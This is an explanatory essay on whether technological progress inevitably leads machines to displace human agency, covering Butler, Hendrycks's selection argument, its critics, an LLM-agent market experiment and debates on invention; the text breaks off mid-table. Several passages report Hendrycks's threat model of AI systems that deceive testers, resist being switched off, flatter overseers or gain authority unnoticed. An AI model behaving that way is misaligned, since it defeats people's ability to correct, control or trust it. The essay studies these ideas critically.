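# Whether technological development inevitably leads to machines displacing human agency

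## What it would mean for machines to displace human agency

Human agency is people's ability to make the decisions that shape their lives and societies, and to have those decisions take effect. Since 1863 critics of technology, and later computer scientists, have argued that technical progress erodes this ability and must eventually destroy it. Machines, they argue, will come to decide better than people, people will come to depend on them, and machines will finally run the world, either with humanity as their dependant or without humanity. Opponents reply that people can keep control of what they build, that human work will stay valuable alongside machines, or that institutions will slow the change and redirect it.

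The worry now appears in surveys of experts as well as in essays. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, lists "loss of human agency and autonomy" among the risks of AI. Its description takes in people who delegate key decisions to AI systems as well as systems whose decisions diminish human control. That covers a driver following a phone and also a government unable to switch off the software that runs its economy. The claim is easier to test when broken into three steps:

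- (a) Engineers will build machines able to replace human judgment.
- (b) People will let those machines decide.
- (c) People will then be unable to take the decisions back, and machines may replace them altogether.

Route planning shows how (a) and (b) can be true while (c) is false. A navigation app compares many routes against live traffic within seconds, which no driver can do. Drivers who use one commonly follow it without thinking about the route. Yet a driver who distrusts an instruction can take back the decision immediately and with almost no effort, by ignoring it, reading the road signs or switching the phone off.

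A better app would not change that. Step (c) would require a world with no road signs, no maps, and no steering wheels in cars. Drivers would then still have the legal right to choose a route but no means of doing so. Some couriers already have less choice than a private motorist. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes management software in ride-hailing and logistics that allocates and sequences tasks and sets performance metrics for workers. But the firm can rewrite or drop the software, so the courier has lost a decision to an employer who uses a machine. An expert in the survey of 272 feared a similar shift on a larger scale, in which people would rely on the tools of two AI companies and the owners would gain influence. That would be a transfer of power between people, which can happen without any machine escaping human control.

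### What AI systems can do in December 2026

AI systems are strongest where a computer can check the result. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In software, the nonprofit METR rates tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March that the length of task a leading model could finish about half the time had gone from roughly five hours to roughly twelve between two releases ten weeks apart, though the error range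 on the newer figure ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Judgment lagged behind coding: models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ordinary office work gives a similar picture. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular tasks of their own research institute, Epoch AI. The two best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for a human employee, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Their successors also missed the standard when Hong (2026) tested them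 for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Step (a) is therefore true of a growing set of tasks but not yet of judgment in general. People disagree about how fast the rest will follow. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths estimated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. However, METR's rating for the best models' evaluation designs rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) judges Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, but adds that this definition leaves out most actual jobs. None of these results identifies a kind of judgment that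 machines can never acquire, or a date by which they would have judgment in general.

Epoch's experience also suggests how (a) turns into (b). Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. When output meets only two-thirds of the criteria, a person still has to find and fix the faults. There is much less reason to keep a person involved once the output is good enough to use without changes.

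### Letting a machine decide

A machine can do a job in place of a person (*substitution*) or make a person better at it (*augmentation*). A navigation app chooses the route for the driver and makes them better at driving. People may also keep doing work that machines do better, because of *comparative advantage*. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less other output to produce it than anyone else would, even if another party is better at producing everything. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still benefits from hiring one, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on surgery.

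Delegating work to a machine is different from letting it make the decisions, and people who use AI treat the two separately. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged how much work an AI agent should do separately from who should keep authority over consequential decisions. Someone might want software to find flights and fill in the forms, then wait for approval before paying. Heavy use of AI is therefore weak evidence that people have given up decisions.

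*Delegation* here means letting a machine make a decision while people can still, in practice, take back the authority to make it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind stress that delegating a task transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work. They classify tasks partly by reversibility, the degree to which anyone can undo the effects. This differs from being able to withdraw the authority. Nobody may be able to undo a trade that a program made at noon, but the bank has only delegated the decision, because it can bar the program from trading at one o'clock. Less obviously, authority can be hard to withdraw even when the effects are easy to undo. Software that sends out routine invoices makes no single decision that matters much, and each error is easy to correct, but a firm that has lost the staff, records and know-how to run its billing any other way may be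 unable to do without the software.

A *handover* gives a machine authority that people can no longer, in practice, take back, though the law may not mention the change. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction to AI systems that advise organisations. A system that picks which options a board sees, and how to frame the trade-offs, can steer the result even though only the board votes. Theories of delegation usually assume that the organisation can revise the limits it has set, which is no longer true under a handover.

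*Human oversight* is a person's duty and ability to check, correct or stop what a machine decides. An official who must sign off on a thousand automated decisions a day, with no time to examine any of them, has the duty but not the ability, so the decisions are made without human oversight.

Step (c) could also come about without (b), if a system pursuing a badly chosen goal acquired authority that nobody granted it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish this possibility from the slow accumulation of dependence, because the two have different causes and may need different safeguards. They also argue that each transition on either path needs its own argument. For example, showing that people delegate a great deal does not show that they can no longer reverse it.

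### Why a rich society could still be disempowered

*Disempowerment* is people's loss of influence over outcomes, whether or not they keep formal authority or material comfort. It is different from losing a skill. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines conversations with AI assistants, draws a similar distinction for individuals. It counts a user as disempowered when their perceptions become distorted or their judgments and actions stop being authentically their own, and does not count a lost skill that affects neither. The survey of 272 experts is broader and includes becoming "cognitively enfeebled" among the possible results of delegation. The narrower definition works better for the argument from (a) to (c), because people have dropped many skills that machines made unnecessary and kept their say over the things they cared about. Forgetting how to read a map, for example, becomes serious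 if map-reading was the only way to overrule a navigation app.

People can become wealthier and still lose agency in this way. An heir whose money sits in a trust, for example, may receive a generous allowance but have no power to choose the investments, dismiss the trustee or set the size of the next payment. A society would be in the same position if machines ran its farms, factories and ministries so well that everyone lived better than before, but no vote, strike or court order could change the machines' goals. People would then have no way to protect their standard of living if those goals changed.

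Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as people losing both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and any realistic way to regain it. They allow that this could coexist with material prosperity. To keep their agency, in this view, people need working institutions through which they can set important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but they need not supervise every action or understand every component. Writers on AI use the term "gradual disempowerment" for a slow loss of such influence without one decisive event.

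Whether people succeed when they try to withdraw authority from a machine is a better test of whether machines have displaced human agency than figures for income or life expectancy, which cannot settle the question. Even a failed attempt would not show that the displacement is permanent, since a better-prepared one might work.

*Replacement* goes further, with machines taking humanity's place as the beings that run the world, whether or not humans go extinct. If most people were disempowered but a small group still gave the orders, that would not be replacement. Extinction needs a further argument, because people live all over the planet in very different circumstances, and a process that ruined the world's institutions would still need some way to kill the survivors.

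### Three meanings of "inevitable"

*Technological determinism* is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Most historians of technology reject it, though some determinist claims are much stronger than others. The word "inevitable" also has stronger and weaker meanings, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

In its strongest sense, "inevitably" means that displacement happens whatever anyone does. If this claim rests on a general law about powerful technologies, one lasting exception would disprove the law. For example, a society might decline to build a machine it could have built and profited from, or take a decision back from a machine despite strong incentives to leave it there. A determinist can always reply that the refusal has not ended yet. That reply is hard to rebut, but it leaves the determinist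 with a prediction that has no deadline and is therefore compatible with anything that happens.

A more guarded version of the claim is that displacement happens unless rivals coordinate. The cause is *competitive pressure*, the losses that firms or states suffer when they decline a technology their rivals adopt. The owner of a freight company may prefer human dispatchers but install automated ones after competitors begin to deliver a day sooner. This version would be false if companies or states regularly refused on their own and did no worse for it. A successful agreement among rivals would show that people can avoid displacement, but it would not refute the claim about what happens without an agreement. Agreements that collapse as soon as one party sees an advantage in cheating would support the claim.

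People who call something inevitable often mean only that it is likely. No single exception refutes that, so the evidence has to come from many cases. The claim would be weaker if organisations often took decisions back from machines when they wanted to, or if forecasts of displacement kept missing their dates.

Each uncertain step also makes the whole sequence less likely. The probability of the sequence is the probability of (a), multiplied by that of (b) if (a) is true, multiplied by that of (c) if both are true. If each of these probabilities is 90%, the sequence has a probability of about 73%, and if each is 70%, about 34%. These numbers are only illustrations, and they exclude cases in which a machine takes authority without people granting it, so the total risk could be higher. The sequence would be inevitable in the full sense only if all three probabilities were 100%.

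## From 1863: machines as a rival line of evolution

The claim that machines will succeed humanity as rulers of the world appeared in print less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On June 13, 1863, the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines", signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman who ran a sheep farm in the province and later became a novelist. Six months earlier, he had explained Darwin's theory in the same newspaper, in a dialogue that Darwin liked enough to send to an English editor. The letter, included in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), applies the theory to clocks and steam engines.

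### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler first points out that machines had developed much faster than living things. People had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, while animals and plants had barely changed. He then argues that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals, because people keep and copy the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. The watch, for example, descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. Butler also gives an example of a vestigial organ, the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad foot that kept the hot bowl off the table.

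People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler expected to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He thought humans would become the inferior race over the ages and stand to machines as horses and dogs stand to humans. The machines would treat people kindly, he thought, because they would need people to feed, repair and above all build them. Machines already helped make other machines in 1863, but one that could reproduce without people seemed very remote. Meanwhile, more people every day were spending their lives tending machinery.

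Butler concludes that machines will eventually become supreme, and he calls for the immediate destruction of every machine. To anyone who objects that people cannot destroy them, he answers that this proves "the mischief is already done" and human servitude has begun.

The letter is partly a joke, but people still seriously argue that depending on machines means serving them, and Butler's version of the argument fails. He counts the lever as a machine. No human society could destroy all its levers, wedges and pulleys and survive, so by his test servitude began in the Stone Age, and failing the test in 1863 did not indicate a new danger. People can also need machines in general and still be able to overrule any particular one. A hospital cannot do without electricity, but its managers decide what the electricity runs. And Butler writes that machines would be at least as badly off without people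 as people would be without other animals, so if dependence were servitude, machines would be slaves too.

A weaker claim still holds, namely that depending on a machine makes it harder to take a decision back from it, and that this can get harder until nobody can do it. People would then have handed the decision over to the machine, but this has to be shown for each particular decision and machine. The steam engines of 1863 made almost no decisions that people could have wanted to take back.

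An earlier step in the argument also has a gap. Usefulness to people explains why watches became smaller and more accurate, but not why machines that keep becoming more useful should eventually rule people.

### Machines as limbs

Butler answered himself two years later in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts"), which the *Press* published on July 29, 1865. He calls it a mistake to treat machines as living things and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He sees them instead as extra limbs of the human body. An ape that picked up a stick gained a longer arm, and its mind grew because its hand had more to handle. Butler describes an umbrella as an organ for keeping off rain, a pocket-book as holding part of its owner's memory, and a railway train as a giant's foot that five hundred people can own at once. A race with no tools at all, he says, would not be human. On this view,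 better machines augment people by making them more capable.

The comparison to a limb works for a stick, which goes where its owner points it. It works less well for machines with the self-acting power that Butler had described in 1863. A dispatching program makes decisions rather than just carrying them out as a limb does, and calling it a limb does not settle whether its owner can still overrule it.

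People would not all gain the same limbs. Butler argues, with some irony, that the rich are the most highly organised creatures on earth, since a rich man can command the power of a thousand horses and travel to England whenever he likes, while a poor man stays where he is. So even if the limb theory were correct, people could still lose agency to other people's machines.

In a related modern theory, Paul Rainey and his co-author Hochberg argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. They compare this with the fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. The idea is still speculative, and the comparison is somewhat unsettling because one of those microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy but has lost most of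 its genes and can no longer live by itself.

In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave his two positions to rival writers in an imaginary country. The opponent of machines, whose treatise begins in the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, fears the speed at which machines are changing rather than any existing machine. He wants to stop this change "while we can still check it" by destroying the more advanced machines, even though they are harmless. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without bees, yet nobody denies that it has a reproductive system.

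More importantly, he uses competition among people to explain how machines could go from servants to masters. Machines cannot struggle for existence, so their owners do it for them, and an owner who stops improving his machinery falls behind those who continue. He also no longer calls for destroying every machine, only those people can do without, because people owe their way of thinking and feeling to machines.

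His opponent replies that machines are extra limbs for humans. The Erewhonians side against the machines, destroy every type in use for less than 271 years, and then fight a civil war over it. A novel is not evidence about what real societies would do, but Alan Turing cited the book in 1951 when he predicted that machines would take control, and later writers made its point about competition central to the argument.

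### The argument rebuilt

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how humanity could lose out without any machine conquering or outwitting it. He imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on things people value for their own sake, such as play, art and friendship, while others spend everything on growth. Unless the valued activities are also the best way to grow, the second group will hold a larger share of the world in each generation. In one scenario, people hand over their mental functions one by one to more efficient modules, until a highly complex economy is running with nobody conscious in it.

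In Bostrom's account, displacement is inevitable unless rivals coordinate. He argues that a coordinated policy could change which traits give an advantage, although under some conditions the policy would have to be global.

The fullest version for AI comes from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Wherever all three hold, evolution by natural selection follows, whether or not the things evolving are alive:

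- **Variation.** Individuals differ from one another. AI systems differ because armies, companies and private users want different things from them and set them different goals and limits.
- **Retention.** Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers adapt existing models, reuse designs and training data, and imitate rivals. Exact copying is unnecessary.
- **Differential success.** Some variants spread faster than others because of the traits they have. Customers adopt the more accurate or cheaper system, and its maker builds more like it.

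Web browsers meet all three conditions. Google's Chrome spread because of features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, other browsers copied it, and Internet Explorer died out. Microsoft, which made Internet Explorer, now builds its browser on the same technology as Chrome.

Hendrycks supports the conditions with an equation published by George Price in 1970, which gives the change in the average value of a trait from one period to the next:

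change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

Here z is the trait, w is how much each individual grows or multiplies, W is the average of w, and Δz is any change in the trait as it passes on. None of these quantities is specific to genes. The first term is selection, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait grow or multiply faster. The second term is zero if every individual passes on the trait unchanged.

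### A market that drifts towards full delegation

If firms that let AI make all their decisions start with 1% of a market and outgrow the other firms by 5% a year, the ratio of their share to everyone else's starts at 1 to 99 and rises by 5% each year. They hold half the market after t years, where 1.05^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.05, or about 94 years. If they outgrow the rest by 50% a year, they reach half in about 11 years.

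If z is 1 for firms that delegate fully and 0 for all others, the market-weighted average of z is the delegators' market share, and Price's equation gives its yearly change. With a 5% advantage, the share rises by only 0.05 percentage points in the first year and is still about 10% after 50 years. In the year after it reaches half, it rises by about 1.2 points. AI could come to run the economy without anyone in this market wanting it to, and for decades hardly anyone would notice this starting to happen.

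A rule that cancels the advantage of full delegation stops the process. A regulator might require a human review that costs as much as full delegation saves, or insurers might charge that much more to cover firms without reviewers. The covariance would then be zero, and the delegating firms' share would stop changing. If the rule took effect in year 50, those firms would keep their 10%, and only a rule that made full delegation a net loss would shrink it. The rule also has to apply to every firm in the market, or the exempt ones will keep growing.

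The figures assume that the advantage lasts for decades and that firms never change their policy. Imitation would speed the process up, and expensive failures would slow it down. The advantage may also be negative, since a firm that dismissed its reviewers while AI output was as faulty as in Epoch AI's trial would probably lose customers. Even if delegating firms took the whole market, that alone would establish step (b) but not step (c).

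### Why selection might thin oversight and favour selfishness

Hendrycks expects managers to check an AI system's work carefully at first, then stop when months or years without a correction make the checking seem wasteful. After a year of getting good advertisements from detailed instructions, a firm may find it more efficient just to ask the system for a new campaign. Broad assignments like that work better if the system also has a bank account, control over other AIs and the power to hire and fire. Firms that keep paying human reviewers may fall behind firms that do not.

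This is the most persuasive part of his case because it depends only on ordinary cost-cutting. Its obvious weakness, which managers might overlook, is that a year without errors shows that everyday errors are rare but gives little evidence about a disaster that happens once in twenty years.

He makes a more ambitious claim about the character of the systems. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, intentionally or not. A system told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will do better whenever it can gain from an undetected offence. People will switch off an easily removed system more often than one their daily operations depend on. A system that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

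Animals sometimes sacrifice their own interests to help others, but Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons for this would not protect people. Animals help their relatives, and AIs would be more closely related to one another than to us. Animals also return favours, and highly capable AIs would have little to gain from ours. He does not rule out that very intelligent systems would discover morality by reasoning. For this to protect people, morality would have to be discoverable this way, be good for humans, and govern what the systems do, and he would not bet humanity's future on all three being true.

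His definition of selfishness is so broad that it covers an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless, even if the AI has no concept of a human. Power looms were selfish in that sense too, though they could not resist being removed from a factory. Such examples therefore do not show that selection will produce systems that resist being switched off.

### The breeding objection

Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates. But breeders have made many of them meek and obedient, largely by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use this example against Hendrycks. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but object that the conditions don't specify who does the selecting or what for, and the resulting traits depend on both. Blind selection in the wild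 tends to produce selfish creatures, while selection by people produces whatever traits they want, which sometimes include aggression, as in fighting dogs. They accuse Hendrycks of using the broad meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, and the narrow meaning to predict selfishness.

Biologists usually identify domestication by human control of reproduction, and by that standard AI is domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small variations. Engineers also redesign systems in large steps and borrow ideas from unrelated products, which makes the process even less like natural evolution. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AI systems for lethality.

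Hendrycks had anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he replies that the people selecting AI systems are not free to choose what they like. Competition compels a company to pick the system that keeps it in business, so "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". A system that understands what its testers are looking for may behave well until the tests are over, and once other systems depend on it, it may be too late to select against its faults.

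Boudry and Friederich find the point about deception circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They are right that deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from, but it could explain why breeders fail to remove selfishness that arose another way, such as through a flaw in training.

The disagreement is over what buyers and developers can see and are willing to pay for. Dog breeding supports both sides. Breeders wanted pugs with flat faces and got them, but the shape of the skull also made the dogs struggle to breathe, which no breeder was selecting for.

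### Selection among AI systems in an experiment

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, produced a similar side effect with AI. They put twenty agents at a time into a market for arithmetic. All ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were altered copies of the five most profitable agents' prompts.

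One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other charged agents one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote and did not fine mistakes. Agents in this market started out using about 309 tokens per problem, which would have bankrupted a typical agent in five rounds. By the end they used 160, and accuracy had fallen to 10%. Surviving prompts contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy fell because the market favored agents that wrote less, but the model needed to write out its working to get the sums right.

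The agents never learned the payment rules or how well they had done, so none of them could have planned this. Random changes to the prompts do not explain it either. In a third condition, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy rose to 67%, but the rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs.

The result supports Hendrycks on one point, which is that selection for something buyers want can also produce something they do not want, without anyone intending it. It also supports the breeders, since the market that penalized mistakes got accurate agents. Neither market produced self-preservation or a grab for power, and the experimenters controlled the creation and removal of every agent. The bad outcome occurred in a market where the buyer never checked an answer. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that bad agents should do worse where customers verify the work,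 but point out that in some fields customers cannot or do not. Those fields include much of the work that calls for judgment, where AI output is hardest to check.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the breeding objection further than Boudry and Friederich do, arguing that developers select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. On this view, the danger is that AI reinforces people's unrealistic beliefs. Hendrycks also predicts flattery, since testers reward answers they believe to be true, even when the answers are false. A sycophantic AI does not seize anyone's authority, but it is a poor source of information for an overseer who needs to hear that a plan has gone wrong.

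### Who controls reproduction

At present the strongest pressure on leading AI systems is training, which automatically and repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on an objective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts this with developers and users discarding systems that perform badly after release, a pressure that could matter more in future. Developers choose the training objective but have much less say over which products a whole market keeps.

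Butler thought people would be safe under the machines because each side needed the other. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), which opens by quoting his letter, presents a mathematical model in which mutual need is not enough to keep people safe. In the model, an AI lineage that helps people reproduces less in the short term, though its help strengthens people's capacity to support AI. Selection can still favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour if the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone. But when the help is too poorly targeted, selection favours no help at all, even among AI lineages that cannot restore themselves.

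In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguished safe from dangerous selection much as Boudry and Friederich do. Their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment (abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*). They want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Szathmáry warned that AI might otherwise replace or at least dominate humans.

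Boudry replied in the same journal that evolvable AI is "not yet" a Darwinian threat. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), however, he calls natural selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, and says it works in computers as well as in living things. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he describes as weak and speculative the rival argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent machine a reason to preserve itself. He and Friederich had already agreed that AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if they copied themselves and competed without supervision, like domestic animals gone feral. The two camps largely agree about what would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is.

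AI systems now do a growing share of the work of designing their successors, as *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes. At least initially, though, humans will decide which systems receive computing power, and this is the closest equivalent to a breeder's control. A company that let its models design, train and release the next generation would be delegating that decision. It could reverse the delegation as long as its staff could still refuse the computing power without too much harm to the company. If people lost that ability, natural selection might not take over. Boudry and Friederich think it plausible that intelligent systems would plan their own development, deliberately choosing which traits to keep, as a breeder does. Selfishness would then be less likely to evolve by accident, but people would no longer control which traits were kept.

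## From 1922: whether a powerful invention can be refused

If people can decline to build machines that replace human judgment, as a dog breeder can decline to breed dogs, then step (a) is not certain. But if every useful invention is made soon after its parts become available, then when one person declines to make it, somebody else will.

In their 1922 article "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas offered evidence that they are. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people seemed to have made independently, including calculus, natural selection, the telephone and sunspots, which four astronomers found in 1611. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their comment on six rival claims to have put an electric motor on a railway: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Ogburn did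 not think inventions made by only one person counted against this idea, since nobody needs to invent something already widely known.

The list includes some weak examples. It attributes findings about heredity to Gregor Mendel in 1865 and to three botanists in 1900, and a gap of 35 years is poor evidence that discoveries are made as soon as they become possible.

### What multiple discovery shows

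The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. He called independent multiple discovery the normal pattern in science, and thought that a discovery made only once was what needed explaining. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested this on more than 40 million journal articles by looking for papers that had independently replaced the same older paper in later researchers' citations. The results support Merton's main claim that discoveries come more from the state of knowledge at the time than from individual genius, but they don't support his statistical model.

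That model treats discovery as a Poisson process, in which researchers make each possible finding independently and at the same average rate. If the average is one discoverer per finding, the chance that exactly k people make a given finding is e^(−1)/k!. About 37% of findings then have no discoverer, 37% have one and 26% have two or more. A science could therefore make many discoveries more than once and still miss over a third of what it might have found. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, with some discoveries made many more times than the model predicts. Those may have been close to unavoidable, but this is little evidence about the rest. Two papers can also displace the same predecessor by solving its problem in different ways.

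Independent discoverers are also less independent than they look. *Measure for Measure* points out that researchers who have never heard of each other still share the scientific knowledge of their day. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium, but both started from the same European chemistry. This suggests that the method was easy to find given that chemistry, but it does not show that every society would have developed the chemistry.

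Societies that had no contact with one another make a better test. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly argues that ancient technologies appeared in much the same order on different continents. Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* summarises the economist Matt Clancy's middle position, that a different history would have changed the timing, sequence and details of inventions but led to broadly similar kinds of technology. Clancy suggests that there may be an enormous number of possible technologies but only a small number of useful ones, so inventors who start from different places end up with the same few.

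### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that all societies interested in technology must develop it in the same order, with the steam-mill following the hand-mill and nuclear power following electricity. As evidence, he cited simultaneous invention and the absence of leaps, noting that nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700. He also thought many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do 25 or even 50 years ahead.

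In his account, the order holds because engineers are limited by what is already known and by what their industry can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. James Watt and Matthew Boulton needed iron cylinders accurate enough to fit a piston, which required a metalworking industry, specialised firms and the capital to support them.

These constraints determine how early an invention can come, but they do not force anyone to make or use it. Heilbroner said he knew of no empirical studies of the question, but he gave an example. Manufacturers introduced interchangeable parts in France and then in England, but they failed in both countries because there was no demand from the government or the market. The system succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive, guilds had never taken hold and the government helped.

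He therefore settled for a "soft determinism", and thought that technology looked like an independent force mainly in one period of history, when markets reward whatever cuts costs and governments have few means of guiding technology. Machines then spread without anyone choosing the overall result. In a later chapter, which the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas quotes in *No True Scotland*, Heilbroner called this pressure an "economic force field". It made the path of technology easier to explain in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. On this view the pressure comes from an economic system. Heilbroner expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967.

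### The Mechanize essay

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that developers have no real choice between AI that replaces workers and AI that assists them, because somebody will build the replacements. The three run Mechanize, a company that works to automate jobs. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not keep from reaching the bottom.

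They begin with a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. People did not design the tree and can only discover what is on it. Once the prerequisites exist, the invention soon follows. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876, and British and German engineers first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. The authors estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

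Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that AI arrived when it did because of particular decisions. Google published the design that modern language models use, donors funded OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. This is a fair point about timing, but all three decisions made AI arrive sooner. A group can speed up an invention by itself but can delay it only if everyone else holds back too.

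Barnett and colleagues also cite convergence between separate civilizations. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigation, cities on a grid, money, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They include the wheel in their list of things that separate civilizations invented, but Drago has a good counterexample. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts. He doubts that a lack of draft animals explains this, because people can push a handcart, and the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Societies with the same problem and the same idea therefore do not always arrive at the same solution. But wheeled transport did spread through the region after the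 Spanish brought it, which fits Barnett and colleagues' view that a technology's adoption can be delayed but not prevented.

The last step of the argument concerns AI. One can clean a room by giving a cleaner better tools or by building a robot that needs no cleaner. Even with better tools, a person still has to be in the room, so the number of people limits how many rooms can be cleaned. A thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once without anyone there. The authors think this applies to virtually every job, and that countries that decline to automate will quickly fall far behind.

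Simple arithmetic shows the strength of this argument. If cleaning a room takes an hour by hand, and machines take over everything except a three-minute inspection, one person can finish at most 20 rooms an hour, however fast the machines become. Only dropping the inspection removes that limit, but this saves just three minutes' pay per room and leaves the hotel to bear the cost of every unnoticed fault. In work where one mistake can ruin a firm or kill a patient, the inspection may be worth paying for until the machine is extremely reliable. The argument is also about labour, and a hotel cleaned by robots still has a manager who sets prices and hires staff. It gives companies a strong reason to try to automate the manager too, but it does not show that they will succeed.

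The authors say that full automation is inevitable and would be good, bringing abundance, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They do not discuss who would make decisions in such an economy or what would happen to wages. The essay ends by inviting readers to apply for engineering jobs at Mechanize, so its authors gain if talented people believe resistance is pointless. Drago, who co-founded a company building AI models for individual users, has a commercial interest on the other side. These interests do not make either argument wrong, but they are reasons to check the examples.

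### Six attempts at refusal

The authors base their historical case on bans that failed. The table lists three of their examples alongside two they try to explain away (nuclear power and cloning) and one they omit (Japan's restriction of firearms).

| Technology | What people refused or restricted | How long | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Most states able to build them have not done so | Since 1945 | Partial: protection by an ally that has them |
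| Nuclear power | Austrian voters kept a finished plant from opening in 1978; Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 | 48 years so far in Austria | Yes: coal, gas and hydropower, later wind and solar |
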